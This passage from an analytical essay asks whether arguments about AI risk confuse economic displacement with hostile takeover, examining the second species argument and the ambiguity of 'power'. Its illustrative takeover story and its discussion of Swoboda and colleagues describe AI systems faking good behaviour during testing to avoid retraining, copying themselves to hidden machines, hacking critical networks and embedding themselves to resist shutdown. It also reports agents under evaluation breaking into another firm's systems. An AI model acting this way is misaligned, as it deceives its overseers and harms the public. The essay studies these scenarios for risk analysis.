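# Whether AI risk arguments confuse economic displacement with hostile takeover

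## The two outcomes and the premises each one needs

In many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), humans end up losing control of their own societies. This could happen in two main ways. People may hand their jobs, and later their political roles, to AI systems that do the work better or cost less. Or AI systems may seize control while people try to stop them. Researchers, journalists and officials often describe both outcomes with the same words, so an argument for one can be mistaken for an argument for the other. People disagree about whether the best-known arguments make this mistake. Settling that disagreement requires a clear account of each outcome and what would have to be true for it to happen.

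### Two stories with one ending

In the first story, AI takes over people's work without any machine disobeying them. It begins at Hammer Co., an imaginary firm in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. A technology company releases robots that make hammers faster than people can, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that can run the business side. Hammer Co.'s chief executive likes the staff and wants to keep them, but a rival buys the robots and customers want the cheapest hammer, so Hammer Co. has to follow or close. Other industries do the same, and so do armies, because an army that waits for human decisions is slower than one that doesn't. If the story continues for a few decades, government ministries follow too. AI systems draft the laws, assess the taxes and police the streets, and the ministers who sign the papers no longer understand the reasoning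 behind them.

In the second story, a company trains a very capable AI system whose goals differ somewhat from those its developers wanted. The system behaves well in every test because a failure would lead the developers to retrain it. After release, it copies itself to machines its owners do not know about and breaks into the networks of banks, power companies and armed forces. Engineers notice and try to shut it down but fail, as do the governments that step in after them. Some years later, AI systems run the factories and the ministries, much as they do at the end of the first story.

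In the displacement story, humans lose economic and then political influence because people and institutions choose AI for the roles that humans held. Humans cede a role or a decision when they give it up in this way, even if competition left them little choice. In the takeover story, AI systems actively seize control by force, deception or other illegitimate means, against human resistance or in ways that forestall it. The philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" in much this sense in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, for AI systems "actively seizing power". Both stories end in disempowerment, the loss of human influence over what happens, however it comes about. Disempowerment can also happen in other ways, and Bales mentions a group of people who use AI to seize power over everybody else.

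### What displacement needs

An argument that displacement will happen rests on four premises:

1. AI does most of the work that people value, better or more cheaply than humans do.
2. The people who hand out that work, such as employers, generals and ministers, choose AI for it.
3. No collective brake stops them.
4. Human influence depended on the need for human work.

If the conclusion is that all humans lose their influence, and not just most of them, the argument needs a fifth:

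5. The owners of AI systems, and the officials who direct them, lose their hold as well.

Slowing economic displacement takes collective action, as the Hammer Co. case shows. A single firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty loses its customers to rivals and doesn't slow displacement. A law, tax or treaty could, because it would bind the rivals too.

The step from economics to politics depends on the claim that people have had influence because their work was needed. Jan Kulveit defended this claim to CBS News. He co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced the term gradual disempowerment, the thesis that displacement alone could end human influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. He argues that states need their citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight in the army. He compares a state that runs on AI to an oil state, which can do without most people's taxes and tends to be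 authoritarian. The comparison has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. These exceptions matter because anyone who thinks that votes, courts and property rights would survive without the economic support can accept that AI will do nearly all the work and still reject the political conclusion.

Even then, some humans keep their power. If the owner of Hammer Co. dismisses the staff and keeps the profits, the staff have lost influence and the owner has gained it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes two ways the owner could lose it too. The systems' decisions may become too fast, opaque or complex for useful oversight, or people may trust the systems so strongly that they stop checking. The report refers to research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with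 what an automated system recommends. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, described a third way to CBS News, in which people lose skills they stop practising and no human is left who can fix something when it breaks. These mechanisms do occur in single workplaces, but the premise is about a whole class of owners and officials who have strong reasons to protect their position, and studies of people who follow automated advice are weak evidence that this whole class would lose its influence.

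### What takeover needs

The premises for takeover are different:

1. AI systems are able to overcome human resistance, or to forestall it.
2. They have goals that conflict with human control.
3. In their situation, seizing power serves those goals better than lawful means would.
4. The safeguards fail.

Experts disagree about how capable an AI would have to be to take over. The latest edition of the same review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), lists abilities that might be needed: carrying out long plans without help, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring, persuading people, and copying itself to new machines. An AI would have to combine several of these in the real world over a long period.

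Conflicting goals usually enter the argument through misalignment, where a system has goals its developers or users did not intend. Bales sets out the standard reasoning. Some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Power, meaning whatever helps with a wide range of goals, is useful for nearly any goal, so many of these systems will seek it by acting to gain resources, influence or freedom from control. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that a system's goals leave room for human interests. Bales takes this reasoning seriously but guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

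Conflict can also arise without misalignment. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* raises the case of one person who tells a sufficiently capable system to resist all interference and ignore any later request. The system would at first be doing exactly what its user wanted, but if it succeeded, the outcome would still be a takeover.

Short versions of the argument tend to skip the premise about lawful means. Bales's first example of power is money, which a system could steal but could also earn. Showing that AI systems will seek power therefore doesn't show that they will take it unlawfully. The argument also needs a reason why unlawful means would look better to the system. One possible reason is that its developers are about to retrain it and honest work would not stop them.

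Official accounts include this premise in a broader one. The 2026 edition names three factors that would all have to be present: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gave nearly the same three in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He was responding to an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Agents can meet all three conditions and break rules in a contained episode, but that doesn't show whether similar agents would ever do better by seizing control of a society. The terms "propensity" and "misaligned goal"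 are too broad to settle that question.

### Where the lists overlap

Economic displacement and hostile takeover both require highly capable AI, and the premises for both are easier to satisfy when people deploy it widely. But the two outcomes don't necessarily require the same kind of AI. A robot that makes hammers can displace workers without being able to deceive people or recognize when it is being tested, and a system that breaks into military networks could help with a takeover even if it costs more than an accountant.

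Deployment links the two outcomes more closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of a system's surroundings that affect how much damage it could do: how critical the processes it touches are, what resources and channels it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot ranks low on all three. A system with access to cloud computing could do things the chatbot can't, such as set up new computing resources for copies of itself. Displacement raises all three, because an AI that replaces the operators of a power grid, for example, needs access to the grid's controls and permission to use them.

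Still, either outcome can happen without the other. Suppose engineers solved the alignment problem, so that every system did exactly what its owner wanted. A takeover could no longer start from a training error, but Hammer Co. would still dismiss its staff, perhaps sooner, since obedient robots are a better purchase. If instead every country reserved most jobs for humans and enforced the rule, displacement would stall, but a misaligned system in a research laboratory could still try to break out. Evidence that a model can manage a factory is relevant to both outcomes, while evidence that it lied to its testers is relevant only to takeover, and layoffs at the factory are relevant to displacement.

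### Equivocation, missing premises and causal claims

An argument equivocates when a word changes meaning partway through, so that the argument only looks valid. A textbook example is "Feathers are light; what is light cannot be dark; so feathers cannot be dark." Both premises are true only if "light" means low in weight in the first and pale in the second.

An example about AI has the same shape: "AI will outcompete us, whoever is outcompeted is defeated, so AI will defeat us." "Defeated" can mean that someone lost a contest, as a chess player or a hammer maker might, or that someone was overpowered, as one army might be by another. If the word has the milder meaning throughout, the argument is valid but only concludes what it began with, that humans will lose the contest for work. If it has the harsher meaning throughout, the argument is still valid, but the second premise is false. Firms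 often lose their markets without anyone overpowering their owners, and the best chess players have been losing to computers since the 1990s without being overpowered. The argument seems persuasive only if a reader accepts the second premise in the mild sense and then reads the conclusion in the harsh one.

More evidence will not fix an argument that relies on a word changing its meaning. A missing premise is a different fault. The argument "AI will do nearly all the work, so AI will overpower us" uses its words consistently but leaves out a premise, perhaps that systems which do all the work will have both the means and a reason to throw off human control. Once the speaker states that premise, other people can attack or defend it, and if they defend it successfully, the argument works.

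Someone may hold that displacement leads to takeover, because people who have handed their power stations, banks and armies to AI will have little left to resist with, and sooner or later some system will take advantage. This claim commits neither of these faults, since it treats the two outcomes as separate, with one causing the other. The effect comes in degrees, and displacement might double the chance of a takeover but still leave it small. Anyone accused of confusing the two outcomes can reply that this causal claim is the missing premise in the argument above, but they then need to support it.

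Short arguments often leave out premises, so one that appears to confuse economic displacement with hostile takeover may rest on premises stated elsewhere. Even if the argument is fallacious, its conclusion could still be true, because AI might defeat humanity in the harshest sense for reasons unrelated to the labour market.

### Words that cover both outcomes

"Take over" is the loosest of the common terms, since it can also describe a lawful change of control, as when a new manager takes over a department. Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that tracks the abilities of AI-driven robots, told CBS News that AI could "literally take over the world" by continuing to automate everything, and contrasted this with rogue AI that hacks into data centres. Without that contrast, the remark would sound like a forecast of hostile takeover. Some people in AI safety define "takeover" by the end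 state alone, and include any future in which AI systems hold most of the power and resources, even if they acquired them lawfully and humans live well. On that definition, it is nearly true by definition that complete displacement ends in takeover, so we can't infer from the claim whether any system will use force.

"Disempowerment" refers to a result without specifying how it comes about, which makes it useful as a general term but risky in an argument. Bales distinguishes three forms. Domination is illegitimate power over humans. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives, beginning with food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These forms draw on two notions of power. Power-over is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the capacity to achieve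 things oneself. Both stories end with humans disenfranchised. Incapacitation is less certain in the Hammer Co. world, where a generous public income might keep everyone comfortable but without a say. Showing that humans would be disempowered in one sense does not establish that they would be disempowered in another, and Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require AI to gain power on a scale for which the case is still speculative.

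Officials mostly write of "loss of control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the sources of risk. The United Nations panel similarly defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its page for the brief on the Hugging Face incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls capable agents with conflicting goals "one possible route" to that result, which leaves room for others. Both definitions concern control of a system, which is different from control of a society. In the Hammer Co. world, every owner might still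 be able to switch off every robot, but nobody would dare because that would cut off food and tax revenue as well as hammer production.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* separates the two kinds of case. It distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions and oversight then lapses, from active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight. The report adds that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would, and warns that the field has no standard terminology for these cases.

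The 2026 edition moves the distinction to a footnote. The main text defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". That definition could include the later stages of the first story, when regaining control would mean shutting down an economy. But the footnote limits the discussion to active scenarios and refers readers interested in passive ones to a section on human autonomy. That section is mainly about individuals, covering AI companions, the quality of information and reliance on automated advice. It says losses of individual autonomy might add up across economic and political systems, but calls this possibility "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods to measure it.

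Passive loss of control is also narrower than displacement. If five owners directed all the AI in a country and everyone else had lost their say, displacement would have happened without loss of control in the sense of systems outside *anyone's* control.

Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both passive ceding and active undermining in its definition of loss of control, along with gradual changes through which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks. This distinction is based on speed, which is a poor guide to whether AI systems seized anything. A takeover could involve years of deception, and a war could push two governments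 into handing most of their decisions to AI within months.

An evidence review from October 2026 shows why the boundary matters. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The review covers only AI systems that seek power and resist correction without any human intending it, and excludes passive and delegated routes. Uuk and colleagues also use "power-seeking" in a technical sense, which they distinguish from the ordinary sense of political or economic power. Someone who cited the verdict as a finding about Hammer Co. would be equivocating on "loss of control", whichever side of the argument they meant to support.

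## The argument that AI would be a second intelligent species

One popular argument is more open than most to the charge of sliding from displacement to takeover. It starts from the fact that humans run the planet and other animals don't, credits this to human intelligence, and infers that humans will lose control to AI once AI is the more intelligent of the two. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, named it the second species argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page by a research group that collects arguments about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), sets it out roughly like this:

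1. Humans dominate other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" appears with better cognitive abilities, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
3. AI will be that species.

Losing control of the future could mean either displacement or takeover. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), from the same group, gives a version with a harsher ending, in which AI comes to dominate humans in the same way humans dominate animals. But humans dominate animals in many ways, including ploughing up their habitat, breeding them and shooting them, so "in the same way" doesn't specify which of these AI would do.

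### Versions of the comparison

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. AI Impacts quotes the passage, which comes from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, explains the name. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the line that led to humans, who developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world.

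Russell's wording doesn't specify how humans might lose their supremacy, but other versions of the argument involve conflict. In a 2015 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom responded to the idea that people could switch off a dangerous AI by asking why chimpanzees and Neanderthals hadn't switched off humanity. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI would be better at this than we are. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, assumed a rivalry. He argued that if two species both want to be the dominant one, "they are going to have conflict", and concluded that humans and machines had better merge.

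Ngo is more careful about motive, and says that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth *if* AI systems don't want to obey us. Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* reduces the argument to one premise, that advanced AI would be like a second and more powerful species, and the conclusion "That's scary". Carlsmith admits that this is "very far from airtight logic".

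### Intelligence and dominance

AI Impacts lists several objections to the claim that intelligence explains human dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them. A calculator is better at sums than any human. Human dominance may also come less from individual brains than from culture, the knowledge people store and pass on.

The point about culture may not be very reassuring, because Grace and Young's version already credits human dominance to coordination as well as cognition, and AI systems might be good at both. Ngo expects that once there are many human-level systems, they will advance partly by copying themselves and learning from one another. The calculator example is weak evidence too, because humans became dominant without being the best at every mental task. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*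 (2019), notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, and that this doesn't protect them from us.

The elephant example is a better objection, since it shows that greater intelligence isn't enough for dominance. AI Impacts avoids this problem with a narrower premise, that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it. Elephants and moths seldom want the same things, so they are no exception. But this premise only implies that AI would win its conflicts with humans, so the argument still has to show that there would be conflicts.

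### Two arguments from one comparison

The missing steps depend on which conclusion the speaker wants. If the conclusion is displacement, a fuller version would run:

1. Humans run the world because they do its thinking better than any other animal.
2. AI will do that thinking better than humans.
3. People will want AI that can do this, and will build it.
4. They will deploy it widely in the roles that give humans their influence, and no collective brake will stop them.
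5. Humans will not keep their influence without those roles.
6. So humans will lose their influence.

The comparison with other animals supplies the first step. It also slightly supports the fifth, since gorillas have no role or say in human affairs, although they never had votes or property to protect them. The second step is a forecast about technology, which the history of apes can't support. The third and fourth steps have no counterpart in that history, because gorillas didn't commission humans or give them control.

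An economic argument has to fill this gap. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, estimates that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable living standard by rich-country measures would raise world output almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion, which is reason enough to build the technology. Competition of the kind Hammer Co. faced would then spread it. Grace and Young separately list a very similar argument, which they call "loss of control via inferiority." In it, AI becomes much better than humans at making decisions, so people give it most of them and lose control. This version doesn't mention animals. They also give the objection that people already own software far superior to them at many tasks and haven't lost power by using it.

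If the conclusion is takeover, the steps are different:

1. Humans can overcome the resistance of other animals because they are more intelligent.
2. AI will be more intelligent than humans, so it will be able to overcome or forestall human resistance.
3. People will want such AI, build it and deploy it widely enough to give it an opening.
4. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with human control.
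5. Seizing power will serve those goals better than lawful means would.
6. The safeguards will fail.
7. So AI will seize control.

The comparison supplies the first step and the inference from intelligence to capability in the second. It doesn't explain why people would build or deploy AI. Nor does it establish the fourth and fifth steps, because humans, who have acted against other species on a huge scale, had appetites and fears from evolution that AI may lack. Ngo concedes that human success took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence, and that his own case may rely too much on treating AI as if it were human. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes, complains that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, sees no reason for AI to have an instinct for self-preservation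 unless people build one in.

Russell replies that no instinct is necessary. A machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. This may be a good answer, but neither it nor Carlsmith's longer, six-premise argument for takeover relies on the comparison with gorillas. Even a motive for gaining power leaves open whether an AI would use that power against people, which is the question *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* takes up.

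Ngo's full argument supplies the missing premises. He claims that people will build AI much more intelligent than humans, that these systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own, that the goals will be misaligned, and that the systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third. He is least confident in the second, that AI will pursue large-scale goals. Comparing AI with humans makes this claim the easiest to overlook, because humans obviously pursue such goals.

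The short argument from AI Impacts therefore has missing premises, but it doesn't equivocate as long as "lose control" keeps its broad meaning. Someone would equivocate if they defended the steps of the displacement version, by showing that companies want AI and that it can do the work, and then drew the conclusion of the takeover version. Russell and Ngo don't do this. Russell uses economic incentives to explain why people will build powerful AI, and a separate claim about misaligned objectives to explain why they might lose control of it. Ngo puts the concentration of economic power under "structural changes", outside the second species argument. In 2020 he gave little credence to arguments that such changes would cause lasting harm, because few people had examined those arguments in depth.

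### Dependence on human supply chains

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, July 2023), reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones extinct. The only examples they know of involve humans, and less intelligent species have also driven more intelligent ones extinct. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than the plants.

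They write that when one species does cause another's extinction, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming the other species, or by changing the other's climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands. AI can't hunt people, although it could kill a great many if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on what people choose to build. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people provide its energy, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humans, who are as necessary to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us.

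They grant that in a fully automated economy, where machines did all the mining and shipping, built the power plants, chip factories and data centres, and laid the internet cables, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous and kill them. In 2023 they thought such an economy was a long way off, partly because robotics was developing much more slowly than AI software.

That economy would result from displacement taken almost to its limit, with AI doing even the work that keeps AI running. On their account, then, displacement is a precondition of one kind of takeover, in which AI gets rid of people altogether. Someone who accepts this can treat progress in automation as evidence about takeover without confusing the two. But the progress is only evidence that one obstacle, AI's need for humans, is shrinking, and losing that need wouldn't give an AI a reason to attack them.

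Richards and colleagues were answering people who predict extinction, and their argument works better against that prediction than against the prediction that humans will lose control. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to leave them in charge. Humans depend on plants for oxygen and still clear forests when they want the land. An AI that needed miners and electricians could seize control long before robots could do either job, and use threats or wages to keep people working.

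### Checkpoints

Richards and colleagues add that the road to full automation would be long, and that each major step along it would give people a chance to intervene. Other people have made the point more bluntly. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote Pinker's advice on how to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer: "don't build one". They also quote Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because people might misuse it.)

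One reconstruction of the argument includes five points at which people could intervene. They could decline to build superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, deny it weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down when it became a threat.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that all but the first come too late. By definition, a superintelligence would far exceed humans at planning, persuasion and technical work. It could make money on the financial markets, talk people into helping it, and hack into weapons facilities through software flaws unknown to the defenders. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, and could prepare by storing copies of itself in many places or by embedding itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that a shutdown would cause widespread disruption. If people had already chosen AI to run the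 grid, economic displacement could have embedded it there without any effort on its part.

This is a stronger reply to Schmidt than to Richards and colleagues. An AI that makes a fortune on the markets can pay people to mine copper, but it still needs those people. If Swoboda and colleagues are right, AI could take control before displacement had gone far, and would then depend on human workers until robots could replace them. The Noema argument doesn't rule out this kind of takeover without extinction.

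The first checkpoint looks more promising to them, but it would work only if people recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and everyone able to build it then stopped. AI models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and researchers still understand little of how the models work inside. Companies that expect to profit also have a reason to play down the danger. As evidence, the paper points out that no leading lab joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit where one of the paper's authors works. A single refusal is weak evidence of what companies would do if the danger were plainer, but a company that stopped alone would face the same problem as Hammer Co.

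### Two ways to outcompete a species

Arguments that reason from animals to AI often rely on the word "outcompete", which covers two kinds of competition that ecologists distinguish. In exploitative competition, one species harms another indirectly by using up something they both need. In interference competition, one species harms another directly. *Patchiness and Co-Existence of Indigenous and Invasive Mussels at Small Spatial Scales* gives defending a territory, growing over a rival and chemical competition as examples.

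One species can outcompete another and also attack it. Barred owls have spread into the forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the northern spotted owl lives. *Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management* (Srivastava, Van Lanen and Parshad, 2026) uses survey data from the Oregon Coast Range, where the number of sites with barred owls rose from 3 to 124 between 1990 and 2015 while the number with spotted owls fell from 110 to 48. Barred owls eat a wider range of prey, and spotted owls that live near them may have to settle for poorer habitat. Barred owls are also heavier and sometimes attack spotted owls. Spotted owls call less when barred owls are around, which may make it harder to defend a territory or attract a mate.

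The standard mathematical description of such a contest, the Lotka–Volterra model, has one equation for each species. For a population of spotted owls *x* living alongside a population of barred owls *y*, it is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*r* − *px* − *qy*)

Here *r* is the rate at which spotted owls would multiply with no competition, *p* measures how much they hold one another back, and *q* measures how much each barred owl holds them back. Srivastava and colleagues show that *q* = *e* + *i*, where *e* is the effect of exploitation and *i* the effect of interference. Only the total appears in the equation, so a good fit to the owl counts doesn't show how much of the decline came from lost food and how much from aggression. To learn more, the researchers had to extend the model. They tried a term that slows the spotted owls' population growth as barred owls become more common, and it improved the fit.

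Economists apply the same equations to firms and technologies. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva (2021), in *Resource competition and technological diversity*, point out that the equations specify neither what the competitors compete for nor how they compete. Their own model includes only exploitative competition, but one technology can still eliminate another. If all the firms depend on a single scarce resource, only the technology that can break even on the least of it survives, even if no firm sabotages a rival.

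The word "outcompeted" also combines exploitation and interference. The staff of Hammer Co. lose to exploitation, since the robots win the customers whose money used to pay their wages. An AI that disables a military network to stop people from shutting it down is using interference. Showing that AI will outcompete humans for work gives an estimate of exploitation (*e*) but no information about interference (*i*).

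The parallel isn't exact, because economic displacement depends on people choosing AI, whereas no one chose the barred owls. The remedies differ as well. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that culling barred owls from about 40% of their occupied territories each year would reverse the spotted owls' decline. A cull reduces both kinds of competition, while a law that reserved jobs for humans would reduce only exploitation.

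### A prompt for concern

Carlsmith calls the comparison an "intuition pump", meaning a story that brings out an intuition, rather than a proof. He often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. Ngo likewise separates how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it. He borrows an analogy from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine, or that the aliens would be hostile, and still think it worth preparing for their arrival.

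The comparison's gaps matter less if it is used only to prompt investigation. It gives one real case in which a species with new mental abilities ended up deciding what happened to the others, so people can't assume that humans will stay in charge just because they always have been. That is a good reason to investigate what AI systems will aim at and who will be able to overrule them, but it isn't an estimate of the danger. Ngo warns against claiming that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, partly because such a low figure would suggest that the concepts and arguments were confused. Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction from AI but object to making it a global priority, since governments and researchers have limited attention and AI already affects workers, privacy and security. Settling that disagreement would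 take estimates of probability and cost, which the comparison doesn't provide.

Carlsmith also points out two ways the prompt can mislead. First, people get to build these aliens, while the gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. Second, the comparison draws on a story of conflict between species, in which the newcomer appears mainly as a threat. Someone who pictures a rival species arriving will first ask whether it is hostile. That is the right question about takeover, but someone asking it would miss what happened at Hammer Co., where nobody was hostile.

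## How the word power can hide a missing step

Another argument that capable AI would defeat humanity is that if AI systems gain a great deal of power, humans will end up with less. In a 2024 working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Bales argues that this doesn't follow, because "power" means one thing in the usual explanation of why AI would seek it and something else in the inference that humans would lose it. He then looks for arguments that reach the same conclusion without this equivocation.

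### The simple argument

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
3. So humans will lose power.

Bales calls the property in the second step a "dual nature". He avoids the more familiar term "zero-sum" because using it would require measuring everyone's gains and losses on a single scale and showing that they cancel out.

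One person can gain power-to, the capacity to achieve things, without anyone else losing it. Bales gives the example of a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The researcher gets rich and can do more as a result, and the patients can also do more because they are healthy.

Power-over, the capacity to make others act differently, is always held over someone, but even that person may not be worse off for it. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers, so it would be wrong to say that the coach disempowers them. People are certain to lose only when the power over them is illegitimate, and Bales calls such power domination. He doesn't settle what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether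 the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it.

The first step of the argument is about power-to, since AI systems are usually expected to seek power because it helps them achieve things. The second step is false if "power" means power-to throughout, as the example of the cancer researcher shows. Reading "power" as domination throughout makes the second step true but leaves the first unsupported, because the usefulness of money doesn't show that AI will control anybody. Bales sums up by saying that power-over has a dual nature, which is slightly too strong given his own example of the coach. Correcting this widens the gap, since the first step must now show that AI will gain *illegitimate* power over someone. That someone might not be human, although Bales thinks humans would probably be among the losers if AI gained power widely at others' expense.

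Bales doesn't attribute the simple argument to anyone, and careful versions avoid it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Carlsmith's six-premise argument, which includes a separate premise that some misaligned systems will seek power *over humans*. That premise needs its own defence, and Thorstad doubts that it has one, since a person can find money useful without being willing to rob a bank. Summaries are more likely to skip the step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) opens by describing researchers who expect AI to pursue "power over humanity" because power is useful for a wide range of goals. Tarsney is reporting their reasoning, and he raises the gap himself at the end of the paper.

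Political theorists disagree about whether power-to and power-over are different things. In *Power to and power over* (2012), Pamela Pansardi argues that they are two aspects of one concept and describe the same social facts. Peter Morriss defended the distinction in reply, and *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judges the exchange inconclusive. Bales's objection doesn't depend on who was right, because it only requires that one party can become able to do more without anyone else becoming able to do less. Pansardi still treats the two aspects as distinguishable in analysis.

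### What humans could lose

"Humans will lose power" is also ambiguous, so Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Each has its own requirements.

On one well-known view, AI systems could dominate people just by having power over them, even if they never used it. Bales thinks domination in this potential sense is fairly likely if AI systems become very capable, run the main economic and military systems, and have no need to take account of human interests. He therefore concentrates on whether they would actively use the power. But the potential sense matters for displacement, because an AI that people had put in charge of the army and the economy could dominate them without having seized anything, if they could no longer overrule it.

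Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, the ability to do things, so AI could cause it without giving anyone an order. It includes losing the ability to get food and shelter, form friendships, and find meaningful things to do.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean the loss of humanity's influence over civilisation. This condition is hard to meet, because any process in which humans play a central role would prevent it, even the whims of a single dictator. If five owners ran the world through obedient machines, humanity would not be disenfranchised in his sense, even though almost everyone would have lost their influence.

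One of these losses can happen without the other. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People might live very well on Earth while having no influence over nearly everything that happens.

### Repairing the argument through power over people

Bales then tries to supply the step that the simple argument leaves out. One way is to show that AI systems seeking power-to would also seek power over humans. He suggests they might do so both to use people's work to achieve their goals and to stop people from switching them off or building rivals.

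Whether such control would be domination depends partly on what makes power legitimate. Suppose an AI becomes wealthy and hires people at good wages for its own purposes. This is domination if power over people is legitimate only when the holder uses it *for* their benefit, but it may not be if it is enough that they do benefit. Bales leans towards the stricter view, while accepting that the benefits can outweigh the harm. On the stricter view, many ordinary employers who have power over their staff dominate them. An argument that AI will dominate humans in this sense could therefore be sound without showing that anything close to a hostile takeover will happen.

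An argument that moves from control to the other losses needs a further assumption about the systems' goals. An AI might be able to protect itself from people just by keeping a few dangerous technologies from them, as governments already do. Bales thinks the danger is greater if some systems have what he calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. For example, a stock-trading system might have the narrow goal of advising on one trade within the next minute, or the broad goal of making as much money as possible, with no limits on how or when.

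A system that pursued the broad goal as hard as it could would never have enough. It might incapacitate people by working them as hard as possible and suppressing even slight interference as a threat. It would also have a reason to direct civilisation's resources towards its goal, which would disenfranchise people. The one-minute adviser would have little use for those resources. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broad goals.

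Controlling people also makes sense for AI systems only if their capability falls within what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. They must be strong enough to control us, but not so strong that they can do everything better themselves and have nothing to fear from us, since they would then have little reason to control us. An AI that can overpower governments but still needs human miners and electricians is in this zone.

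If capabilities improve fairly smoothly, AI should pass through the zone at some point. But the zone might not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to need human labour or fear human anger. Bales says that a system with uneven abilities could be strong enough to seize power but still too weak at some tasks to do without people. He also says that a system that kept improving might control people for a time and then leave them alone. He adds that this repair is most straightforward if force serves an AI better than trade, which he thinks is far from inevitable.

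### Repairing the argument through resources

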